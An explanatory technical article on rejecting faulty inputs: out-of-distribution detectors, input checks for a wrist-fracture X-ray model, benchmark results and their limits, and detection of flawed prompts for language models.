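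Probes that used the difference in activity with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%. However, these probes had an advantage, because the labels also came from comparing replies with and without the image. The labels are also uncertain, since a model can interpret an X-ray correctly and still give the same answer it would have given without it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, and in the other, it builds a false picture internally and answers from that. If so, cleaning up the wording of questions would prevent only the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis because they found correlations and didn't alter the model's internal activity to see whether its replies changed.

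### Comparing replies in use

A system can also protect users by running each question with and without the image, then withholding the answer or alerting a person if the image made no difference. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart-imaging models that also compared replies to altered images and reworded questions. The individual models still produced mirages, but the combined system's mirage rate fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

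A simple version of this check, which withholds every answer that stays the same without the image, works badly for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a wrist model outputs "no fracture" whenever it receives no image, and 80% of the patients have unbroken wrists. The check would block all the correct "no fracture" answers. The comparison is more useful for long descriptions, which are unlikely to match by coincidence, or over many cases, where the answers should vary with the diagnosis if the model uses the image.

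It is also poor at catching a mismatched image, because an unrelated picture, such as a knee X-ray, may well change the reply. To catch one, the system needs to check whether the image suits the question. Miah and colleagues do this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which they use to measure how closely parts of the image match the question. Their check accepts 10% of faulty inputs and correctly sorts 83.5% of all inputs as related, unrelated or blank. *CLIP-UP* (2025) also uses CLIP to detect unanswerable questions, but in Miah and colleagues' comparison it had an AUROC of 78%, compared with 92% for a larger system that combined their check with others.

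Neither approach detects a misfiled X-ray. When Miah and colleagues paired questions from ReXVQA with the wrong chest X-rays, their CLIP score identified the mismatches no better than chance, with an AUROC of 49.7%. If the X-ray shows the right body part but belongs to another patient, the hospital has to catch the error from the patient's records.

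## How input checks and out-of-distribution detectors reject bad inputs

Developers can make a product reject bad inputs by placing checks around the main model, starting with the one that needs the least computation. In a product that detects wrist fractures, ordinary code would inspect the file, and a small classifier would identify the kind of image. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would then use the main model's calculations to score how much the image differs from the training data.

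### Three layers of checks

Abdelkader and colleagues recommend checking an image's format, dimensions, contrast and resolution. These checks catch damaged files, images of the wrong size and all-black pictures. Code can also compare the details in the file with the request, which catches a CT slice sent by mistake or an X-ray of the wrong side if the file is labelled correctly. Because each rule tests for one fault, the rejection message can include the specific fault.

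Simple rules also catch some inputs that more sophisticated methods miss. In the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the ViM detector accepted every all-white image, which one line of code could catch by checking whether all the pixels have the same value. But simple rules can't recognise what an image shows, so random static can pass a contrast check, and a knee X-ray can pass a label check if a clerk has labelled it "wrist".

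The next layer is a classifier trained to tell wrist X-rays from other likely inputs, such as knee X-rays, chest X-rays and photographs. Valdenegro-Toro warns that a classifier trained on foreign data tends to fail on kinds of foreign data it hasn't seen, and advises using one only where the foreign inputs are well known and expected. Misfiled X-rays meet that condition, since the body has a limited number of parts and a hospital has thousands of labelled examples of each. But the classifier might well label an unexpected input, such as a veterinary clinic's X-ray of a dog's leg, as "wrist".

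The OOD detector is there for inputs that nobody thought to list. The table shows what each layer can be expected to do.

| Input | Format and range checks | Input-type classifier | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged file | Reject | Never receives it | Never receives it |
| All-black image | Reject | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Knee X-ray labelled "wrist" | Miss | Reject, if trained on knees | May reject |
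| Random static | Usually miss | Unreliable | Often reject |
| X-ray of a dog's leg | Miss | Unreliable | May reject |

Every extra layer also rejects some valid inputs. If three layers each wrongly reject 2% of valid X-rays, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A hospital that can tolerate losing 5% of valid X-rays should therefore apply that limit to the whole chain rather than to each layer.

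### Maximum logit and energy

Since softmax discards the overall level of the logits, many detectors use the logits directly. The *maximum logit* score is simply the largest one. The *energy score* uses all of them:

energy score = log(sum of e^(logit) over all the classes)

The logarithm is natural. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy as the negative of this number, so a familiar input should have low energy and a high energy score. The table compares the scores for a model with three classes.

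| Logits | Highest softmax share | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 4 | 4.07 |
| 8, 5, 4 | 94% | 8 | 8.07 |
| 8, 8, 4 | 50% | 8 | 8.70 |

Softmax can't separate the inputs in the top two rows, but an energy threshold of 6 would reject one and accept the other. In the bottom row, the model gives two classes similar scores. A softmax threshold would probably reject this input, yet it has the highest energy score. That is reasonable for checking whether the input belongs to any known class, because a dog that could be either of two breeds is still a dog, but it is a drawback if the aim is to prevent wrong answers.

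The three scores are closely related:

log(highest softmax share) = maximum logit − energy score

Liu and colleagues point out that both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes useful information. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave its top class a share of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

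They also argue that ordinary training raises the energy score of the training images. This argument is incomplete, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. The evidence for using energy therefore comes from tests. With thresholds that let 95% of valid images pass, the CIFAR-10 network accepted an average of 51% of foreign images with softmax and 33% with energy. One of the six foreign collections, the resized LSUN set, contains resizing artefacts, but leaving it out barely changes the averages. The AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

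### Distance to the training examples

Just before it computes the logits, a network represents the image as a long list of numbers, its internal features. Distance-based detectors store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image lies from them. The *nearest-neighbour score* uses the *k*th closest training image:

nearest-neighbour score = −‖*z* − *z_k*‖

Here *z* is the new image's list of features, *z_k* is the list for the *k*th closest training image, and the bars mean straight-line distance. The minus sign makes the score higher for images closer to the training images.

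The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the average of each class and uses the smallest:

Mahalanobis score = −min over classes *c* of (*z* − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ_c*)

In this formula, *μ_c* is the average feature list of class *c*, and Σ measures how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Dividing by this variation gives unusual differences more weight. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 within a class and another by 3, and the two are unrelated. An image that is 3 units from the average on the first feature adds (3/1)², or 9, to the squared distance, while the same gap on the second adds (3/3)², or 1.

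A variant called relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of the whole training set, which reduces the influence of features that do little to distinguish the classes. Another, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to the same length.

### Training with outlier exposure

All these scores work on a finished network. Developers can also train the network to make foreign inputs easier to detect. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this in four steps:

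1. Train a classifier on valid images in the usual way.
2. Collect a large, varied set of foreign images, and remove any that also appear in the valid data or the final test.
3. Train for a few more rounds on both sets, with the correct label as the target for each valid image and equal shares for all the classes as the target for each foreign one.
4. Use the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score.

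The training loss for one valid image *x* with label *y* and one foreign image *x′* is:

loss = −log *p_y*(*x*) + λ × [−(1/*K*) × sum of log *p_k*(*x′*) over all *K* classes]

Here *p* is a softmax share, and λ sets the weight given to the foreign images. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images. If a foreign image produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, the part in square brackets is 2.40. Its minimum is 1.10, when each class gets a third, so training pushes the network towards equal shares for foreign images.

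For CIFAR-10, the foreign images came from a collection of 80 million small web pictures. With the threshold set to reject 95% of foreign test images, the average share of valid photographs wrongly rejected fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%.

Liu and colleagues adapt outlier exposure to use an energy score. Training penalises the model when a valid image's energy is above one limit or a foreign image's energy is below another. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of valid images, this method wrongly accepted 3.3% of foreign images, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

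### Training with PixMix

PixMix uses no images with a rejection target. It changes the valid training images instead:

1. Take a training photograph and, about half of the time, alter it, for example by rotating it or reducing its range of colours.
2. Choose a fractal or another complex pattern, or an altered copy of the same photograph.
3. Blend the two by adding or multiplying their pixel values, with random weights.
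4. Repeat the blending a random number of times, from none to about four.
5. Train the network to give the result its original label.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, suggest a possible reason why varied training images help a network reject foreign ones. The variety may make the network rely less on patterns, such as fine texture, that happen to go with a class, so a foreign image containing those patterns would produce a weaker response. They did not test this explanation.

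Developers of a wrist model would need to check that the patterns don't hide fractures. If a fractal covers a hairline crack, the image is still labelled "fracture" even though no fracture is visible.

### Do these methods reject unfamiliar faults?

The results of Hendrycks and colleagues are encouraging because their test collections were separate from the foreign images used in training. A house-number classifier whose only foreign training images were natural photographs became better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs. Variety in the foreign images seems to matter, however, because when the researchers used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise and was no better at detecting new kinds of foreign image.

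*OpenOOD v1.5* reports less favourable results. It divides foreign test images into a *near* group, which resembles the valid images, and a *far* group, which includes images such as textures and digits. It also ensures that no class appears in both the foreign training images and the foreign test images.

| Valid images | Foreign images | Ordinary training (AUROC) | Outlier exposure (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
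| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Far | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Both columns use the maximum softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that foreign training data helps mainly when the test images resemble it. The large gain on the CIFAR-100 near group fits this conclusion, because one of the group's two test sets is Tiny ImageNet and the foreign training images came from other ImageNet classes. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues found the same contrast when they held back whole classes. CIFAR-10 is a partial exception because its far group improved by about five points.

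Theory also suggests that energy-based training has limits. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the valid training data from the foreign training data. In theory, the method therefore learns the same distinction as an input-type classifier, and the proof does not cover other kinds of foreign images. Real networks fall short of the ideal and may generalise better or worse.

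PixMix also has mixed results. In Spratling's CIFAR-10 tests, networks trained with it rejected nearly all the unrecognisable images and were better at rejecting novel classes. But Zhang and colleagues found that, with maximum softmax probability as the detector, PixMix raised the AUROC on ImageNet by less than one point for both near and far images, and with 200 ImageNet classes it lowered the AUROC for near images from 83.3% to 82.2%. Random blobs and scrambled photographs probably have more in common with the fractals that PixMix mixes into training images than an unfamiliar animal does, which may explain the difference.

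### Setting the threshold from valid data

None of these scores has a natural cut-off, so developers set one using only valid inputs held out of training, as they do with the maximum softmax probability. If 95% of 1,000 wrist X-rays must pass and the 50th-lowest energy score is 6.2, the system rejects every input that scores 6.2 or less, whether it is a knee X-ray, a photo of a swan or static. The true acceptance rate may differ from the 95% target, usually by no more than about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 4 with 100.

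A threshold based on foreign data, by contrast, changes with the data. Hendrycks and colleagues report the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the foreign images, which requires a different threshold for each foreign collection. For example, the detector might need an energy threshold of 3 to catch 95% of swan images and 9 to catch 95% of ankle images. A system in use can't switch between the two, so Spratling insists on a single threshold.

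Tuning a detector's settings separately for each test collection has an even larger effect. Suppose a detector misses 10% of noise images and 60% of textures with setting A, and 50% of noise images and 20% of textures with setting B. A researcher who picks the better setting for each collection can report misses of 10% and 20%, an average of 15%. A real system has to use either A or B for both collections, and the average is 35% with either setting.

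Zhang and colleagues avoid this by tuning each detector on a separate set of foreign images. But for ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five foreign test sets. A detector could benefit from anything the images in that collection have in common, so the results on the other four sets are more reliable.

### How the detectors compare

*A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), OpenOOD's public leaderboard, explains that a common test was needed because more than 100 papers in six years had used such different set-ups that nobody could tell which methods worked. The table gives AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5*, which covers 40 methods. ReAct and ASH both modify the network's internal features before computing the energy score. ReAct caps unusually high values, while ASH removes most of the low values and adjusts the rest.

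| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
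| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method is best in every test, and ASH is the best in the table on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. Using energy or the maximum logit instead of softmax helps with far images on ImageNet but makes little difference elsewhere. Near images remain hard to detect, and even ASH scores only about two points higher on them than the simple softmax score. Combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that blends several altered copies of each photograph, raised the near result to 82.2%, the highest in the comparison.

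Most detectors did much worse when the valid test images included damaged photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of known classes. On ImageNet, for example, the softmax score's AUROC for near-out-of-distribution images fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

The softmax and maximum-logit scores add almost no computing time, whereas the nearest-neighbour method and ASH can take far longer. Nearest-neighbour detectors also have to store features from the training images, which for a hospital would mean storing data derived from its patients' X-rays. Zhang and colleagues warn that keeping these features exposes the detectors to privacy attacks.

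These rankings come from networks trained in a standard way. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, using eight out-of-distribution test sets. All 56 had the same design and were trained on ImageNet, but with different methods, so differences in network size or design can't explain the results.

The original network labels 76.2% of images correctly. Among less accurate versions, the correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Among versions at least as accurate as the original, it was −0.08, so accuracy hardly predicts detection in that range. Some detectors, such as ReAct, did clearly worse on the more accurate networks, while others barely changed. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in results, more than either the network or the detector alone.

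The researchers advise choosing a top-ranked detector for a network with standard training. For a network with more elaborate training, they prefer detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour, relative Mahalanobis and Gram. Gram compares patterns of activity across the network's layers. ReAct and ASH depend on activity patterns that newer training methods change.

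Their results also explain why pairing Gram with softmax worked well for Li and colleagues. The softmax score separated foreign images from correctly classified valid images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified valid images with an AUROC of only 67.7%. Gram reached 89.7% in both cases. Softmax scored 84.8% at telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones, while Gram scored 50.0%, no better than chance.

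The hardest cases remain unsolved, even with larger and newer networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of the dataset's 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a striped fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. People had mistaken these images for known classes, so they are unusually difficult. They also come from ImageNet itself, so a detector can't reject them by recognising the style of a different dataset.

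Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on eight networks. When 95% of valid images passed, the best pairing of detector and network accepted 64.4% of the foreign images (its miss rate). For EVA02-L, one of the strongest networks, the lowest miss rate was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues' test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector separately for each test set, so these figures are optimistic. Detectors in the Mahalanobis family had the lowest miss rate on six of the eight networks, although the plain version did poorly in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

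Models that match images with text did better when they had names for the things to reject. The researchers asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave about 19,600 names, and scored each image as follows:

score = similarity to known names / (similarity to known names + similarity to names to reject)

The model SigLIP2 then accepted 51.3% of the foreign images, down from 71.8% with the best score that used only the known names. When the list consisted of the correct names for the foreign images, it accepted 6.0%. No real system would have that list for arbitrary photographs, but a hospital can nearly match it for misfiled X-rays by naming every other body part.

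## What out-of-distribution detection can and cannot show about faulty inputs

OpenOOD and similar benchmarks measure how well a score separates data from two sources. Researchers take some inputs from the training data's source and some from elsewhere, then check whether the first group scores higher. A faulty-input test instead measures whether the whole system avoids giving a wrong output. Its result depends on the detector, but also on the main model's answers, the rejection threshold and any checks in the surrounding code.

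Both tests require a wrist-fracture model to reject random static. They have different correct answers for inputs that are unusual but valid, and for inputs that look ordinary but are faulty.

| | Valid | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical of the training data** | An adult's wrist X-ray from the hospital's usual machine. Both tests want it accepted. | A clear X-ray of a left wrist, sent with a question about the right one. An OOD detector should accept it, but the system should reject it. |
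| **Unusual** | A wrist X-ray from a machine the hospital bought after training. An OOD detector should reject it, but the system should answer. | Random static. Both tests want it rejected. |

Suppose a test set of 1,000 inputs contains 900 typical and 60 unusual valid X-rays, plus 20 typical and 20 unusual faulty inputs. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector accepts the 920 typical inputs and rejects the 80 unusual ones, so its AUROC is 100%. But it misses half of the faulty inputs, and three quarters of the inputs it rejects are valid. Better OOD detection can't reduce these errors, because the detector already separates typical from unusual inputs perfectly.

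The labels in an OOD benchmark can also misstate where an input came from. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose foreign set included a class from the training data. The AUROC was 32.6%, worse than chance, and rose to 91.1% after the researchers corrected the test.

### Why a classifier may accept an aeroplane

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers often lack the information they need. Their argument runs as follows:

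1. Training teaches a classifier to tell its known classes apart.
2. The classifier therefore has no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else. A cat-and-dog classifier doesn't need to know what an aeroplane looks like.
3. Some detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose.
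4. If an aeroplane happens to share the features that distinguish dogs from cats, its features may lie close to those of dogs, and the classifier may confidently label it "dog".
5. A new formula for the score can't recover a difference that the classifier never learned.

In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled 95% of the test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses distances between features, separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

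Li and colleagues also estimated how much error would remain for even the best feature-based detector. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both valid and foreign images, an advantage real detectors don't have. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

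Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the foreign images. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that worked best for detecting a particular set of foreign images, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at spotting textures and iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, so a developer can't make this selection without knowing which faults will arrive.

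Uncertainty is unreliable for a different reason. A classifier may be unsure which object to name in a valid photograph that shows several known ones. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers can also be confident about foreign images. Across 14 networks and three foreign collections, thresholds on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of valid images also accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign ones. Thresholds on the other uncertainty scores accepted more than 60%.

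Some of those acceptances were probably correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Textures, one of the three collections, was contaminated with images from known classes, and its "striped" images are among the critique's main examples of failure. But contamination can't explain the whole result, because a standard ResNet-50 also accepted 70% of the images from iNaturalist, the cleanest collection that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected.

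A language experiment in the same paper illustrates the difference between foreign and faulty inputs. The model, BART, had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold for the uncertainty scores, the system accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from a dataset called SNLI and 83% to 88% from another called QNLI. The OOD benchmark counts all of these acceptances as failures, but the SNLI pairs are valid inputs because they set the same task with sentences from image captions, and the system should accept those that BART labels correctly. It should reject the QNLI pairs as wrong-type inputs, since each combines a question with a sentence that may or may not answer it.

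### Training on outliers and modelling the valid data

When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, it became better at detecting faulty inputs from most novel classes, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on unusual but valid inputs, such as blurred or noisy photographs of the known classes, fell by more than 10%.

Adding a class for "anything else" also gave mixed results. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes.

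A generative model seems more promising, because it learns how probable each input is among the valid data. A detector could then reject improbable inputs. The difficulty is that whether an input is foreign also depends on how probable it is among foreign data:

evidence that *x* is foreign = *p*(*x* among foreign inputs) / *p*(*x* among valid inputs)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Valid numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign numbers follow an equally wide curve centred on 2. Among the valid data, 2 and −2 are equally probable, so a perfectly accurate model of that data gives them the same score. But 2 is about seven times as probable among the foreign data as among the valid data, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. The accurate model has an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, approaches 92% because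 it ranks every number by how far to the right it lies.

Real generative models have similar problems. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected foreign images from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without training on them. A model can also learn too much detail. Suppose half of the valid photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of ten breeds, with the breeds equally common within each species. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat, although both are valid.

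Li and colleagues make a strong case that no detector of this kind comes with a guarantee, but they don't show that such detectors are useless. They acknowledge that training on many varied classes generally improves detection, and that an extra class can work if its examples represent the foreign inputs that will arrive, which is possible when those inputs are misfiled X-rays.

### Catching errors instead of foreign inputs

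Guérin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a stand-in for the real aim of stopping the model's errors, and that researchers should measure those errors directly whenever they have the correct labels. They also consider the definition of an OOD input arbitrary, because only the training images themselves clearly belong to the training distribution.

The experiments paired each of three sets of valid images with nine foreign sets. Three contained novel classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the valid images, and three contained deliberate attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 combinations. The simulated perfect out-of-distribution detector missed some of the classifier's errors even in the tests with novel classes, and it missed a larger share in the tests with altered images and attacks.

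The researchers also ranked six real detectors by how well they found foreign images and by how well they found errors, and the two rankings differed. One detector, Outside-the-Box, rejects an image whose features fall outside the ranges seen in training. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin but didn't stand out at finding foreign images. Most of the detectors used the best possible threshold for each test, so they would probably do worse with one fixed in advance.

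Focusing on errors also suggests that developers could improve detectors by leaving out the training images that the classifier mislabels. They normally use such images as examples of safe inputs when they fit a detector. One of the classifiers mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and leaving them out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%. The share of its rejections that were correct stayed at 68%.

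This evidence supports measuring errors when judging a whole system, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* takes the same position for aircraft landing. The evidence is weaker as an objection to using OOD detection against novel classes. A classifier can't be right about a class it has no label for, so rejecting a novel-class image always prevents an error.

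### The case for out-of-distribution detection

Developers can build an out-of-distribution detector without listing the possible faults, so it has some chance of catching an input that nobody expected, such as an X-ray of a dog's leg.

A detector can also run on live inputs without needing the right answers. Suppose a hospital takes 400 wrist X-rays a day and sets the threshold so that 95% of valid ones pass. It should see about 20 rejections a day, so a jump to 60 would show that something had changed, perhaps because of a new machine. The hospital would see the jump the same day, whereas measuring the error rate requires radiologists to read a sample of the X-rays first. The jump doesn't show whether the model's accuracy has fallen, but the hospital can use it to decide when to check. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, recommends out-of-distribution detection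 for a similar purpose, to flag unfamiliar inputs for further scrutiny.

A detector can flag inputs that a model would get right only by luck, such as an image of a healthy knee that a wrist model labels "no fracture". The model wasn't trained on knees, so a correct answer on one is no reason to rely on its answer for the next. The hospital could learn of this problem from a high out-of-distribution score even if the model's first ten answers were right.

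### What "distribution" means for a language model

A wrist model has one set of training images, so developers can at least compare a new image with them. A language model is trained on much of the web and then trained further. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that this breadth has made the boundary between familiar and foreign inputs less clear.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out-of-distribution for a particular stage of training if it is improbable given that stage's data. A programming request in an unusual format might be familiar from the web text used in earlier training but out-of-distribution for the later stage in which the model learned to follow instructions. If the model fails on such a request, it may have the necessary knowledge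 but not understand what the user wants.

This definition is more precise, but outsiders often can't apply it because many companies don't disclose the training data that a detector would compare inputs with. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can use its own collection of valid requests instead. The detector then measures how far an input is from the product's normal use, which may differ greatly from the model's training data.

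*Contextures* (2025) holds that web-scale data is so broad that test inputs are very unlikely to be absent from it, so only the mix of topics changes. That may be reasonable for ordinary text, but the data can't include an event that happened yesterday. Wang and colleagues use questions about such events to argue that some foreign inputs call for a search tool. These questions are valid, and a system that can look up the answers should do so instead of rejecting them.

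The change may also lie outside the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the task, prompt style, available tools or safety rules can change after training. For example, a request to summarise an attached report becomes faulty if the software fails to attach the report, even though the request's wording is familiar.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that typing errors the researchers added later would be clearly foreign to it. But a story with a few typing errors is still readable, so even this unusually clear definition of "foreign" can't be used to identify faulty inputs.

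### Whether distance scores find flawed questions

*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) tested an OOD-style score on matched pairs of answerable and flawed prompts. The method averages a model's internal activity over the words of each prompt, then subtracts the average over all the prompts. A prompt's score is its angle-based distance from the centre of the answerable prompts, so the method needs no examples of flawed prompts. Du tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

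| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Example of a flawed prompt | AUROC | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | The value of π for a square | 78–84% | In all three models |
| Python code | 30 | The largest item in an empty list | 77–82% | In one model |
| Facts | 10 | The currency of Atlantis | 66–71% | In none |

The AUROCs are probably too high because the answerable prompts that Du scored seem to be the same ones that defined the centre, which pulls the centre towards them. For the factual questions, shuffling the labels at random produced a gap at least as large as the observed one in 36% to 57% of trials, so an AUROC of around 70% is no evidence of a signal. Ten pairs are also too few to rule out a weak signal.

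The result for mathematics is more convincing, but it may partly reflect unusual wording. Many of the flawed prompts mention infinity, the largest prime number or similar things, and Du acknowledges that the study didn't control for how unusual the text was. Some of the prompts, such as 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter, also have an answer.

Even so, the score did better on mathematics than two simple alternatives. Searching the replies for phrases such as "undefined" gave an AUROC of 63% to 73%. Asking each model five times and measuring how much its answers differed gave 30% to 62%, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

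A flaw that leaves the wording ordinary should be much harder to detect this way. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a test set of such flaws, in which a language model inserts a contradiction into a solvable mathematics problem while preserving its style and complexity. The beam problem with a contradictory gauge reading also differs from its valid version by little more than a number. A score for how unusual the text looks would probably be almost the same for both versions, since the contradiction appears only when someone does the calculation.

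Detectors that learn from labelled examples of unanswerable questions can do better. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports F1 scores of 76% to 96% for a method that finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with unanswerable questions. But such detectors need examples of the fault, so they lack the main advantage of OOD detection, which is working without such examples.

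It also works less well on natural questions. On the Reddit questions in CREPE, Wagner found that a similar method separated sound questions from those with false premises with an AUROC of 74% to 78%. Detectors trained on another set of unanswerable questions reached only 65% to 70% on CREPE. Wagner then set a threshold meant to limit models to answering at most 15% of the false-premise questions. Four of the five models met this limit, but coverage was only 9% to about 25%, and a product that turned away three quarters of its users' questions would be of little use.

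### What a tester can claim

A report on a wrist model might contain any of the results below. Each supports a different claim.

| Result | What the tester can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A high AUROC for wrists against knees | The score usually ranks these wrists above these knees | How many knees pass at the threshold in use |
| Few knees accepted at a fixed threshold | The detector stops most knees like these, at a stated cost in valid X-rays | Whether the model reads the accepted wrists correctly |
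| Few wrong answers among accepted inputs | The model and detector together are reliable on this mix of inputs | What happens with a different mix or a new kind of fault |
| Few missed rejections by the whole product, for each kind of fault | The miss rate for each tested kind is probably below a stated upper bound | The miss rate for faults outside the test |
| A sudden rise in rejections during use | The inputs or the equipment have probably changed | Whether the answers have become less accurate |

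The claim must also name the source of the foreign inputs. "Detects 98% of out-of-distribution images" could refer to static, landscapes or ankle X-rays, so a hospital can't tell whether the product would stop a misfiled X-ray. The hospital could check a more specific claim against its own records, such as "Rejected 98 of 100 ankle X-rays from our own two machines, while accepting 95% of valid wrist X-rays."
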